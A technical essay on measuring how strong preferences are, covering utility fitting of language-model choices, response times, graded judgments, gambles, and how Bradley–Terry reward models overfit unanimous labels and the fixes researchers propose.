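Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. In most experiments they collected ten answers at a temperature of 1 for each order of the outcomes, or twenty per pair. They then fitted a Thurstone model with a mean and a variance for each outcome, and called the mean its utility. Larger models were more decisive, and their preferences formed fewer cycles,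 in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Their fitted utilities also predicted their other choices more accurately.

Greater steadiness alone would produce the first two trends. If the chooser in the three-option example chooses once per pair, the results form a cycle 12 per cent of the time at λ = 0.5 but 0.06 per cent at λ = 2. The average distance of the choice probabilities from one half rises from 0.27 to 0.46, although the chooser's values stay the same. Wang and colleagues found the same trends in 20 models that had to carry out the tasks they chose, and concluded that preferences become stronger as models become more capable, but the choices are equally consistent with more capable models simply being steadier.

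Regularization also affects the strengths that Wang and colleagues report. They used a ridge penalty of 0.1 throughout. In an experiment on task length, they added invented observations in case a model always chose the same length.

The third trend in Mazeika and colleagues' results, better prediction, is evidence about the order of preferences. They scored a prediction as correct if it identified the preferred outcome, so the utilities could score 100 per cent even if the gaps between them were badly wrong. For a perfectly consistent model, the fit could approach certainty either by moving the mean utilities apart or by shrinking their variances. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) rules out the second option by fixing every standard deviation at 1. Its decisiveness score reaches 1 for a model that always picks the higher-ranked item, however much or little the items differ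 in value.

Some of the best-known findings in *Utility Engineering* depend less on gap sizes than they might seem to. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. An exchange rate like this is the point where the model is indifferent between the two options. Stretching the utility scale doesn't move that point, so order is enough to find it if the researchers compare quantities close to it. However, they calculated the rate from a straight line fitted to utility against the logarithm of quantity, so the spacing of the utilities still has some influence. Their measure of whether models accept changes to their values depends directly on gap sizes, because it treats reversing a preference as more severe when the utility gap is larger.

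Some evidence suggests that the gaps mean more than order. Mazeika and colleagues chose new pairs partly because their utilities were similar, and short steps like these make a long scale measurable. They also found that as models grew, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. This is their best evidence, because order alone would only place a gamble somewhere between its best and worst outcomes. Utilities fitted at different temperatures correlated above 0.99 in the two models they checked, which suggests that the relative distances are stable, though a correlation would not detect a change of unit.

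Researchers can also avoid sampling altogether. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, read choice probabilities directly from the probabilities a model gives to each possible answer. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) does the same. Gaps of 10 and 30 logits are then as easy to read as gaps of 1 and 3, whereas no researcher could measure such large gaps by counting a human chooser's mistakes. This solves the problem of lost information but leaves open whether the logits measure strength or just steadiness. Asking a model to state its choice probabilities is not a substitute, because in *From Model Choice to Model Belief* the stated probabilities differed markedly from those implied by the model's choices.

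The intermediate proportions in these experiments may not come from graded noise. Mazeika and colleagues found that models without a clear preference often answer "A" every time, or "B" every time, whichever outcome the letter stands for. Averaging over both orders turns this into 50 per cent, which they interpret as indifference. This averaging made the utilities fit better. But if a model always picks either the same outcome or the same letter for each pair, it can only produce proportions of 0, one half and 1, which do not show how far apart the outcomes are. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) count an unreadable answer as half a vote for each option, which also moves proportions towards one half for reasons unrelated to value. They found no reliable improvement when they tried to use models' preferences as incentives for better work.

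Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, question whether a single scale fits at all. They gave seven language models repeated comparisons of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Suppose i usually beats j and j usually beats k. If each option has one value and the noise is the same for all, i must beat k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. All seven language models violated this condition by more than sampling error could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

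The condition does not apply to every Thurstone model. In the example from Adams and Messick, q beats p 62 per cent of the time and p beats r 76 per cent of the time, but q beats r only 74 per cent of the time. The utilities in *Utility Engineering* also have unequal variances, so a small violation does not rule them out. But no set of means and variances can reproduce a cycle if the felt values are independent and normal. One model produced a cycle when asked whom a runaway car should hit. It usually picked a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured picking the old woman over the athlete.

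Chawla and colleagues instead describe choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings plus a rate of random answers, which often predicted choices better than a single scale. If they are right, a choice proportion from one language model has to be interpreted as if it came from a group. A proportion of 90 per cent could mean that the model follows one ordering nine times out of ten and the opposite ordering the rest of the time, and the preference could be of any strength in each.

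## Other evidence of strength when choices never vary

When two pairs both split 100–0, repeating the same questions will not show which preference is stronger. Response times, judgments of how much better one option is, and choices between gambles or exchanges can still differ between the pairs. Using any of these to measure strength requires an assumption that counting choices does not.

### Response times

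An analyst who times each choice can treat a quick one as a sign of a large gap between the options, if people choose faster as the gap grows. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, used this assumption to infer preferences without assuming anything about the shape of the choice noise. The evidence for it is old and fairly solid. The paper cites experiments showing that it holds when people choose between colours, and even when they say which of two numbers is larger.

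In their model, as in Thurstone's, the difference in value between x and y fluctuates from one occasion to the next. Its sign determines the choice, and its size determines how long the choice takes. The main result is that x is worth at least as much as y on average if, within every time limit, the person has chosen x at least as often as y. The noise must average zero, but it can be lopsided and can differ from pair to pair. The analyst doesn't need to know the exact curve that relates time to the difference in value.

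Without response times, an analyst can infer the wrong preference from choice frequencies. For example, someone whose taste for risk varies might, 60 per cent of the time, choose a sure payment of 1 over a one-in-twenty chance of 20. An analyst who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that they prefer the sure payment. But they sometimes strongly prefer the lottery, and on average they value it 0.05 more than the sure payment. Their fastest choices would all be for the lottery, so the response-time test would be inconclusive rather than wrong.

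This result adds nothing for a unanimous pair. Because nobody chose y, x is ahead at every time limit, which establishes only the order. A further theorem compares gaps, provided the noise is symmetric. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times*, restate it using the percentile below which a share 1/(2p) of the winner's response times fall, where p is the winner's choice proportion. This is the 83rd percentile when p is 0.6 and the 56th when p is 0.9, and it approaches the median as p approaches 1. The theorem formally requires p to be below 1, but the reasoning carries over to unanimous pairs. Symmetric noise puts the momentary difference above its average half the time, so the median response time corresponds to the average difference. Of two unanimous pairs, the one with the shorter median time therefore has the larger gap.

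Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani tested the method on two sets of choices between lotteries, one with 60 people who made 960 choices each and one with 30 people who made 200 each. Using only choices that involved a reference lottery, it correctly predicted 76 and 72 per cent of the choices between other lotteries. The standard methods they tried, which ignore response times, predicted at most 60 and 59 per cent. The method was less accurate at predicting how often people would choose each lottery. Its average errors were 21 and 26 percentage points, and at least one standard method came closer in each dataset. This suggests that response times were more useful for ranking options than for measuring the distances between them.

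To get a ratio of gaps, the analyst has to specify the curve. Psychologists most often use the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence for one option over the other builds up noisily until it reaches a barrier. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the formulas. If v is the difference in value and the barriers are at a and −a, then

probability of choosing the better option = σ(2av)

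average decision time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

The choice probabilities match those of the Bradley–Terry model with steadiness λ = 2a. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh(av), approaches 1 as av grows, so when choices are nearly unanimous, the average decision time is about a/v, and tripling the difference in value cuts it to about a third.

The chooser with a λ of 10 values A 1 unit more than B and B 3 units more than C. The barrier a is 5, and the average decision times are 5 seconds for A against B and 1.67 seconds for B against C. The two choice records look identical, but dividing the first time by the second gives the correct ratio of 3 between the value differences. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of that ratio is about 0.35, and about 107 choices per pair reduce it to 5 per cent of the ratio. Counting mistakes could not recover the ratio with any realistic number of choices. A more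 cautious chooser has a higher barrier, which makes the choices even more uniform but helps this method because the times vary less relative to their average.

### Ranking people who gave the same answer

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested whether the relationship between response time and strength of preference is strong enough in real people to be useful. They analysed four datasets. In two, with 61 and 39 participants, people chose between a sure amount of money and a 50/50 bet. In the third, 41 people chose between $25 now and a larger sum later, and in the fourth, 30 people chose how to divide money between themselves and a stranger. Average response times were longest for questions where a person's other choices implied indifference, and fell as the questions moved away from that point.

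They then imitated a badly designed questionnaire. From three of the datasets, they took 4 to 10 questions to which most people had given the same answer, and kept only the people who gave it. They ranked these people by median response time and compared this ranking with one based on choices from the whole experiment.

| What the questions measured | People who agreed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
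| Dislike of losses | 19 | 0.50 |
| Impatience | 25 | 0.59 |
| Dislike of getting less than the other person | 26 | 0.50 |
| Dislike of getting more than the other person | 20 | 0.84 |

Their choices on these questions could not have produced any ranking, so even a correlation of 0.50 is an improvement. But the groups are small, and with 19 people a correlation of 0.50 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.8.

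Response times also predicted which choices people would repeat. In two of the datasets, people answered every question twice. For risky choices, the median time was 2.36 seconds when people later reversed their choice and 1.40 seconds when they repeated it. For choices between money now and money later, the medians were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. After the first round, every question has a record of 1–0, but the response times give some indication of which records will become 1–1.

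Konovalov and Krajbich estimated people's preferences from response times alone, by averaging the points of indifference implied by the slowest tenth of each person's choices. These estimates correlated at 0.44 to 0.71 with estimates from the choices themselves. The method uses the slowest choices because long times occur almost only near indifference. Short times can occur at any strength of preference, so they may be a poor way to compare two very strong preferences.

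### Why fast choices are hard to tell apart

A response time includes the time it takes to read the options and press a button, which does not shrink as the difference in value grows. Suppose this takes 0.5 seconds, and the same chooser faces differences in value of 27 and 81. The decision times are 0.185 and 0.062 seconds, so the measured response times are 0.685 and 0.562 seconds. Subtracting exactly 0.5 seconds from each recovers the ratio of 3 between the differences, but subtracting 0.45 gives 2.1 and subtracting 0.55 gives 11.5. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits* reports that ignoring this fixed time hardly affected how well a system identified a person's best option, but that task requires only the order of the options' values.

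Response times also depend on how cautious a person is. Konovalov and Krajbich imagine Anne and Bob, who both choose $40 in two weeks over $25 today, Anne in 5 seconds and Bob in 10. Anne probably finds the $40 more attractive than Bob does, but their preferences could be identical if Bob demands twice as much evidence before deciding. A unanimous record and an average time determine only v/a, which could be high because of a strong preference or a low barrier. The spread of a person's times could distinguish these explanations, since a higher barrier makes the times less variable relative to their average, but Anne and Bob have given only one time each. It is simpler to compare only pairs judged by the same person, which works as long as that person is equally careful with both.

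*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) builds this restriction into a method for training reward models. The method compares response times only within groups of similar judgments, such as those by one annotator, and uses only their order. On artificial data, it matched the standard Bradley–Terry method with 61 to 83 per cent as many comparisons. However, the researchers generated those response times from the size of the gaps, so the experiment tests the method but not whether real annotators' response times depend on the gaps in this way.

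A choice can also be quick because the answer is obvious. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that people choose quickly and accurately when one option is plainly better, even if the difference in value is small. Someone might choose ten pounds over five as quickly as they would choose a stranger's life over a penny. Neither the choices nor the response times would then show which preference is stronger.

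Response times may be more useful for groups in which everyone chooses once. A hundred people who slightly prefer tea should take longer to choose than a hundred who can't stand coffee, though everyone in both groups chooses tea. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that an analyst can recover the average difference in value from one timed choice per person, even without knowing who made which choice. Their main proof assumes that everyone has the same barrier. They also note that the standard human-preference datasets for training language models do not yet include response times.

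### Graded judgments

The most direct approach is to ask people how much better one option is than the other, on a scale from "slightly" to "much" or as a ratio. This assumes that people know how strong their preferences are and that equal answers represent equal differences between options.

Borg (1988), in *Revisiting Thurstone's and Coombs' scales on the seriousness of crimes and offences*, had 80 students judge all 45 pairs of ten crimes. For each pair, the students chose the more serious crime and graded, as a ratio, how much more serious it was. The graded answers correlated very highly with the choice proportions. The data fitted Thurstone's model very well, and the resulting scales were quite similar to Thurstone's from 1927 and Coombs's from 1967.

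Borg therefore interpreted the ratios as direct estimates of choice proportions. This is encouraging for researchers who want to replace one method with the other, but less so for those who hope graded answers measure something different. Choice proportions among 80 people depend heavily on how much those people agree. Graded answers may follow the proportions closely because they also reflect agreement, or because people agree most about crimes that differ greatly in seriousness. The correlation covers all the pairs together, so it doesn't show whether the ratios still varied among pairs on which everyone agreed. Trynes's crime study had many such pairs.

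Borg also found from the individual answers that 69 per cent of the averaged data combined distinct subgroups of people, who had divided the crimes into sets that they could not compare in seriousness. Someone might rank thefts against thefts and assaults against assaults without thinking that there is any answer to how much worse an assault is than a theft. In a forced choice they would have to pick one anyway, and an average ratio would not show that they could not compare the two.

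The usual objection to ratings is that people use the scales differently. Suppose two people both feel that one gap is twice as large as another, but on a seven-point scale one answers 2 and 4 and the other answers 3 and 6. Dividing each person's answers by their own average makes the two sets identical, but it would also erase any real difference in how strongly the two people feel. And it can't recover the two-to-one ratio for a third person who answers 5 and 7 because the scale has no 10.

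An analyst can check for that kind of squeezing even if the person never wavers. If the answers measure gaps, the answer for A over C should be the sum of the answers for A over B and B over C. Answers of 2 and 3 for the short steps and 5 for the long one pass this test, but answers of 4, 5 and 7 fail because 4 and 5 add up to 9. Passing shows that one person's answers fit on a line, which unanimous choices alone can't show, but that person's units may still differ from other people's.

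### Gambles and trade-offs

A consistent person's choices will still change if the offer changes enough. Suppose someone always picks A over B and B over C. The analyst offers B for certain, or a gamble that gives A with probability q and C otherwise, and varies q until the person values the two equally. If people value a gamble at the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, then at that point

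value of B = q · value of A + (1 − q) · value of C

and therefore

(B − C) / (A − B) = q / (1 − q)

In the three-option example the true ratio is 3, so the person is indifferent when q is 0.75. A chooser with no noise will take B when q is 0.50, the gamble at 0.80, B at 0.70, the gamble at 0.76 and B at 0.74. From these five choices, we can infer that the ratio of the gaps is between 2.85 and 3.17. Noise would only blur the point at which the person switches.

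A choice between gambles can also show directly which of two unrelated preferences is stronger. For example, one coin toss might save a stranger's life on heads and pay five pounds on tails, while another pays a penny on heads and ten pounds on tails. A person who chooses the first toss shows that they prefer saving the life to getting a penny more strongly than they prefer ten pounds to five. A single choice is enough to show this, even if the person would choose the same way every time.

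Mosteller and Nogee used gambles to measure the value of money in 1951. According to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, Mosteller and Nogee looked for bets that people accepted about half the time, treated these as points of indifference, and calculated the values from them. One of Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments found indifference points faster. Each of its 61 participants made 30 choices, and a computer used their earlier answers to pick the next bet. Everyone began with a 50/50 bet to win $12 or lose $7.50, and 44 people refused it. The median participant weighed losses 2.46 times as heavily as gains, which implies indifference to a bet that wins $12 or loses about $4.88. Since q is one half, the formula implies that the gap in value between losing $4.88 and breaking even equals the gap between breaking even and winning $12.

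That may be true, but the participants may also have refused bets because they dislike taking risks, and the ratio reflects both. Suppose A, B and C are worth 4, 3 and 0 to someone who judges a gamble by the average of the square roots of these values. This person would give up B only for a gamble with at least an 87 per cent chance of A and C otherwise, and the formula returns a ratio of 6.5. Someone with the same values who averages their squares needs only a 56 per cent chance of A, and the formula returns 1.3. More gambles would not reveal the error, because the formula fits each person's choices perfectly with the wrong values.

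Whether the attitude to risk belongs in the measure depends on what the measure is for. Kaufmann and colleagues want to know the strength of preferences partly so that an AI system can decide when a risky action is worth taking over a safe one. The figure of 6.5 is right for that purpose, but not for comparing the outcomes themselves, such as how much worse one crime is than another. Attitudes to risk are also hard to measure. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani report that different methods generally agree poorly with one another, and that the same method often gives different results when researchers repeat it.

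Exchanges without risk avoid this confusion but introduce others. If a person would give up at most three hours of leisure to get B instead of C, and at most one hour to get A instead of B, the gaps are in the ratio 3 to 1, provided that the person values every hour equally. If the third hour is harder to give up than the first, the true ratio is higher. People can also accept a delay in exchange for more money. In Konovalov and Krajbich's data on impatience, people chose between $25 now and up to $54 after 7 to 200 days, and the point at which they switched showed how much delay offset the extra money. One participant took the $25 every time, so the researchers had no switching point to measure and had to exclude that person.

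### Pairs far beyond unanimity

The table shows increasing differences in value for the chooser with a λ of 10. The last column gives the q at which the chooser is indifferent if A is worth 1 more than B, and B and C differ by the amount in the first column.

| Difference in value | Average number of choices until a mistake | Average decision time | Chance of A needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,000 | 5.00 s | 50% |
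| 3 | 10 trillion | 1.67 s | 75% |
| 9 | 10³⁹ | 0.56 s | 90% |
| 27 | 10¹¹⁷ | 0.19 s | 96.4% |
| 81 | 10³⁵² | 0.06 s | 98.8% |

Choice frequencies are almost useless for measuring strength in the first row and completely useless after that. Response times easily separate the first three rows, but those in the last two differ by only about an eighth of a second, so a small error in the time allowed for reading and pressing the button would badly distort the ratio. Response times are therefore most useful for distinguishing slight from moderate preferences when both produce unanimous choices. On a seven-point scale, someone who has answered 7 for a difference of 27 cannot give a higher answer for 81. Ratio judgments have no such ceiling, but it is harder to believe that people can report larger numbers accurately.

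Gambles can measure the largest ratios, because the analyst can keep changing the odds until the person switches. But a ratio of a million to one requires a q of 0.999999, and few people could say how their choice would differ at 0.9999999, which would imply a ratio of ten million. Intermediate options help, as they do in bridging: six gambles with q at about 0.91 each establish a ratio of ten, and these multiply to a million. But if the person's attitude to risk inflates each ratio by 10 per cent, the product is 77 per cent too high. And someone who will not accept any chance of C, however small, never switches, so the formula again gives an infinite ratio.

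## Reward models trained on pairs judged only once

Developers of reward models rarely have response times, gambles or repeated judgments. For most pairs of responses, they have a single label recording which one an annotator preferred, so the choice proportion for each of these pairs is 0 or 1. Extreme proportions are an occasional nuisance in a taste test or a tournament, but here they make up almost the whole dataset.

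*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts reward modelling with public contests between chatbots. One contest used 1.7 million comparisons to rate 130 language models, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, annotators usually compare each response with only one other, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. But estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes on the order of N·ln(N) comparisons.

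If every response had its own adjustable reward, the data would consist of isolated pairs, each with a 1–0 record. The reward gap within each pair would be infinite, and the gap between responses from different pairs would be undetermined. A reward model can compare responses from different pairs only because it computes rewards from features, which are numbers the network derives from the text. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on reward differences. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the gap between two responses is the same weighted sum of the differences in their features.

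Reward gaps can grow without limit even when all pairs share the same weights. If the network is flexible enough to fit all the labels, some set of weights gives every chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one. Doubling the final layer's weights then doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every pair, so no finite set of weights minimizes the loss. This is the same separation problem that occurs when scale values are fitted directly.

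### How the gap grows during training

Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly changes each adjustable number in proportion to how steeply the loss falls. The loss for one pair is −ln σ(gap), and its slope is −(1 − σ(gap)). Each step therefore pushes the gap upwards by

learning rate × (1 − σ(gap))

The push equals the learning rate times the probability the model still gives to the opposite choice. That probability shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero.

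For a single pair whose gap is adjusted directly, we can work out the whole course of training. Let time be the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, and let the steps be small. The gap then grows at a rate of 1/(1 + e^gap), and if it starts at zero, it satisfies

gap + e^gap = time + 1

Once the gap is large, the exponential dominates and the gap is roughly ln(time).

| Training time | Gap | Predicted chance of the opposite choice |
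|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 10% |
| 100 | 4.57 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.01% |

Training ten times as long on the same label adds about 2.3 to the reward gap, as much as if the weaker option's share of wins had fallen tenfold.

When pairs share weights, the features also affect how fast each gap grows. A step on one pair changes its gap by the push multiplied by the squared distance between the two responses' features. The gap therefore grows faster between responses that the network represents very differently than between similar ones, even if annotators feel equally strongly about both pairs. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) studies this bias and proposes a way to normalize the updates.

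### Where training leads if it never stops

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the same slow growth occurs with many examples and shared weights. Their theorem applies to logistic regression on data that some set of weights can classify perfectly. The weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ · ln(t) + a remainder

where the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets. The length of the weight vector grows without limit, but its direction settles down to that of ŵ, the "maximum-margin" solution. Among all weight vectors of a given length, the one in this direction makes the smallest gap in the training data as large as possible.

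In a reward model of this kind, the ratios between the gaps also converge, but they depend on the geometry of the features and on which responses annotators chose, because the labels don't record how strong each preference was. Suppose one pair differs only in spelling and another only in the safety of its medical advice, and the two feature differences are at right angles. The maximum-margin solution then gives both pairs the same gap. The gaps would still be equal if the medical difference were three times as long, because the weights can grow separately in each direction.

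Soudry and colleagues also trained an image classifier for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, its error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, but its loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because it became more confident in its remaining mistakes. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise developers to decide when to stop training by the error rate, not the loss. That is sensible if only the classification matters. But a reward model's error rate measures only how often it gets the order of a pair wrong, so a rising loss can be the only warning that the gaps between its scores have become too large.

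The theorem covers plain gradient descent on linear models and, under further conditions, on networks in which only one layer is trained. Most developers train the whole network with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. The steps need not shrink as fast as the gradient, so the gap can grow faster than the logarithm of training time. Soudry and colleagues also found that Adam led to a different direction from ŵ in a small example.

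### What keeps the gaps finite in practice

Shared weights can keep gaps finite when labels contradict one another. Suppose ten different pairs each contain a polite and a blunt answer, and the network's features capture no other difference between the answers. The ten labels then work like ten judgments of one pair. If annotators choose the polite answer in seven pairs, the best-fitting gap is ln(7/3), or 0.85, although nobody judged any pair twice. A larger network may capture other differences and fit all ten labels separately, which removes the contradiction and lets the gaps grow.

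Annotators often disagree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites average agreement of about 63 per cent between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6 per cent among OpenAI's training labellers. If every pair were equally hard and labellers chose independently, 72.6 per cent agreement would correspond to a choice proportion of 83.6 per cent and a reward gap of 1.63. Real pairs vary in difficulty, but a model that gives most of them gaps of 5 or more has probably overfitted the individual labels.

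Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, also limits how large the weights grow. In plain gradient descent it works as a ridge penalty, and training settles where the loss gradient balances the shrinkage. It has little effect in short training runs. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.01, AdamW shrinks a weight by one ten-millionth per step, or 0.1 per cent over 10,000 steps.

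Developers can also add a penalty that rules out infinite gaps. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) identifies a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models, in which predicted probabilities converge to 1. Its remedy penalizes departures from a prior distribution, which guarantees a finite optimum. As with other priors, the gap for a unanimous pair then depends on the strength of the penalty.

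In practice, the main safeguard is to stop training early, often after one epoch. If the network is trained on each pair only once, it has little chance to keep widening the gap between the two rewards after fitting the label.

### One rarely compared option

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) try to explain why reward models often get worse after the first epoch. They imagine three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare options 1 and 2 a thousand times but options 1 and 3 only once. The thousand comparisons fix the gap between options 1 and 2 to within about 0.07. Option 3 has a 27 per cent chance of winning its single comparison with option 1. Maximum likelihood makes the gap between those two infinite whichever wins, so 27 per cent of the time it places option 3 infinitely far above option 1, the best of the three.

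A theorem generalizes this example. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-option problem in which, with a probability of at least 9 per cent, the expected loss of the fitted rewards exceeds that of the true rewards by an arbitrarily large amount. In the proof, the dataset contains an average of one comparison involving option 3. The probability that annotators compare option 3 exactly once is at least 36 per cent, and the probability that the result is wrong is more than 26 per cent.

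The theorem describes the limit of fitting, and the loss grows slowly before then. If n is 1,000 and the mistaken gap has reached 10 in training, the average loss is only about 0.007 higher than it should be, because so few comparisons involve option 3. But a language-model dataset contains huge numbers of options like option 3. Zhu and colleagues note that with more options, the probability of an arbitrarily large loss can approach 1.

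They also show why very short training avoids the problem. If all rewards start equal, after one step of gradient descent each reward is proportional to the option's wins minus its losses, so one unlucky comparison has little effect. Suppose option 1 beats option 2 in 731 of their 1,000 comparisons and loses its only comparison with option 3. The net wins are 461 for option 1, −462 for option 2 and 1 for option 3, so option 1 still has by far the highest reward.

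However, net wins also depend heavily on how often annotators compared each option. Options 2 and 3 have the same true reward, but after one step the gap between them is about as large as the gap between options 1 and 3. If every response appears in just one comparison, each has net wins of either 1 or −1, so without shared features, one step would give every pair in the dataset the same gap.

### Replacing the labels during training

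Iterative data smoothing, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, changes the labels as training proceeds. A label starts at 1 for the chosen response. After each epoch, the algorithm replaces it with a weighted average of the old label and the model's current prediction:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × σ(gap)

Suppose β is 0.7 and the reward gap after the first epoch is 0.5, which predicts a choice probability of 62 per cent. The label falls from 1 to 0.74, and the gap that would fit it falls from infinity to 1.02. If annotators have compared a pair many times, its rewards adjust to the real choice frequency before the labels change much. If they have rarely compared it, the labels move towards the model's initial prediction of 50 per cent before the gap has grown much.

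Zhu and colleagues tested iterative smoothing on artificial problems with 10 or 20 options and 60 comparisons. The standard method's loss on fresh comparisons eventually rose, while the loss under iterative smoothing kept falling until it levelled off. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on conversations from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. A larger reward model labelled the pairs by simulating Bradley–Terry choices, so the true rewards were known. The standard method began to overfit after one or two epochs, but iterative smoothing kept improving. When they trained language models against the finished reward models, the true reward eventually fell under the standard method and continued to rise under iterative smoothing.

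These results support the method's predictions about new data, though the artificial test used a single random seed and no people judged the language models' output. The standard method's accuracy dropped significantly on the conversations but not on a second dataset, of summaries. On the summaries, its losses and accuracies were close to those of iterative smoothing, but the language models trained against the two reward models differed significantly in true reward.

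The method does not discover the strength of a unanimous preference. Zhu and colleagues describe the training of one pair with two equations, in which the gap moves towards the label at a speed set by the learning rate α, and the label moves towards the prediction at a speed set by β. If all n comparisons agree, these equations imply that the gap comes to rest where

n · (1 − σ(gap)) = (β/α) · gap

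This is the formula for a ridge penalty with λ = β/α, so the ratio of the two training speeds replaces the prior. If β is a quarter of α, ten unanimous comparisons lead to a gap of 2.65, the same as with a ridge penalty of 0.25.

Zhu and colleagues prove that when pairs have mixed results and data is unlimited, the algorithm's only resting point makes all rewards equal, so training has to stop before the labels become uninformative. They designed another version for which the true rewards are a resting point, but it performed worse in preliminary experiments and also overfitted.

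### Does one epoch still work best?

Developers still favour training for one epoch. *RLBFF* (2025) trains its Bradley–Terry models for one epoch because such models "are known to overfit" beyond that, citing Zhu and colleagues as well as Wang and colleagues. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on a commercial language model, reports that a second epoch on the same data caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance", which it attributes to memorization. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also use one epoch, with AdamW and a learning rate of 0.00001, but neither presents this as a test of longer training.

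There is also evidence against a strict one-epoch rule. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many Bradley–Terry models with different starting models, data and settings. Eight of the eighteen best had trained for two epochs, and several models with more than one epoch also worked well for training language models. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), accuracy on held-out comparisons had not fallen significantly even after five epochs.

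Part of the disagreement may come from what each study measured. Zhu and colleagues measured the loss, which penalizes excessive gaps, while Malik and colleagues mostly checked whether a reward model gave the best response the highest reward. As in Soudry and colleagues' image classifier, accuracy can hold steady or improve while the loss gets worse. This cannot explain all of the disagreement, since *Command A* reports a collapse in performance. Differences in data, model size and learning rate probably matter too.

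For questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, one part of RewardBench 2 checks whether the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. But multiplying every reward by ten would leave the score unchanged, so even this test would not detect all the gaps growing steadily together.

### Overfitting to the clearest preferences

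Wang and colleagues found overfitting among pairs whose labels were unusually easy to predict, whereas Zhu found it among rare comparisons. They trained ten reward models on the same Anthropic data in different random orders, and measured each pair's preference strength by how much higher the models scored the preferred response than the rejected one, averaged across the ten. For about a quarter of the pairs, this average was negative, meaning that the rejected response scored higher on average even though the models had trained on the opposite label.

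In one pair with a strong preference, the prompt asked for a singer's home address. One response refused and the other offered an address. The average reward gap was 9.16, which predicts that about one annotator in 9,500 would choose the response that offered an address. At the other extreme, two similar replies to a request for a running routine had an average reward gap of 0.0027.

Wang and colleagues then divided the training data into ten groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each. The strongest tenth did not produce the best model. On that group, the training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the loss on held-out data rose. The researchers suggest that these pairs contain simple patterns, which a network can learn without learning anything more general. Softening the labels slowed the fall in training loss and improved performance.

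This is good evidence that easy pairs can encourage overfitting, but weaker evidence that the average gap measures how much people care. The researchers checked the measure by asking GPT-4 to label the held-out pairs. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels on 95.6 per cent of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps, 54.4 per cent of those with gaps near zero and 16.4 per cent of the 500 with the most negative gaps. The gap is therefore a useful guide to whether a label is correct or ambiguous. But a label can be predictable even when people care little about the difference, as with an obvious spelling correction.

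Their findings about wrong labels may be more useful in practice. When they reversed the labels of the two weakest tenths of the training data, models trained on those groups improved. In full training runs, the standard model's performance on the original held-out labels peaked around 4,500 steps, then declined. The methods that corrected or softened suspect labels were more stable.

### Lapse rates and label smoothing

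Two common corrections both seem to limit the predicted probability to 0.95, but they have opposite effects on the gap. One assumes that judges sometimes answer at random. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early paper on training game-playing and simulated robotic agents from human comparisons. They assumed a lapse rate of 10 per cent, meaning that a judge answers at random one time in ten however large the gap. The random answers split evenly, so the probability of choosing the better option is

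p = 0.05 + 0.9 · σ(gap)

With a 10 per cent lapse rate, the predicted proportion approaches 95 per cent as the gap grows but never reaches it. If every judge chooses the same option, a larger gap still makes the record more probable, so the best-fitting gap is still infinite. The same is true of any observed proportion of 95 per cent or more. A record of 99 to 1, for example, gives a gap of 4.60 in the ordinary model but an infinite one with this lapse rate.

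Label smoothing leaves the choice model alone and changes the training target. Instead of 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one, the developer uses 0.95 and 0.05. The loss becomes

−0.95 · ln σ(gap) − 0.05 · ln(1 − σ(gap))

Its upward push on the gap is 0.95 − σ(gap), which is zero at a gap of ln 19, or about 2.94, and negative beyond that, so the best gap for a unanimous pair is finite. The table compares the two corrections for a pair with many labels.

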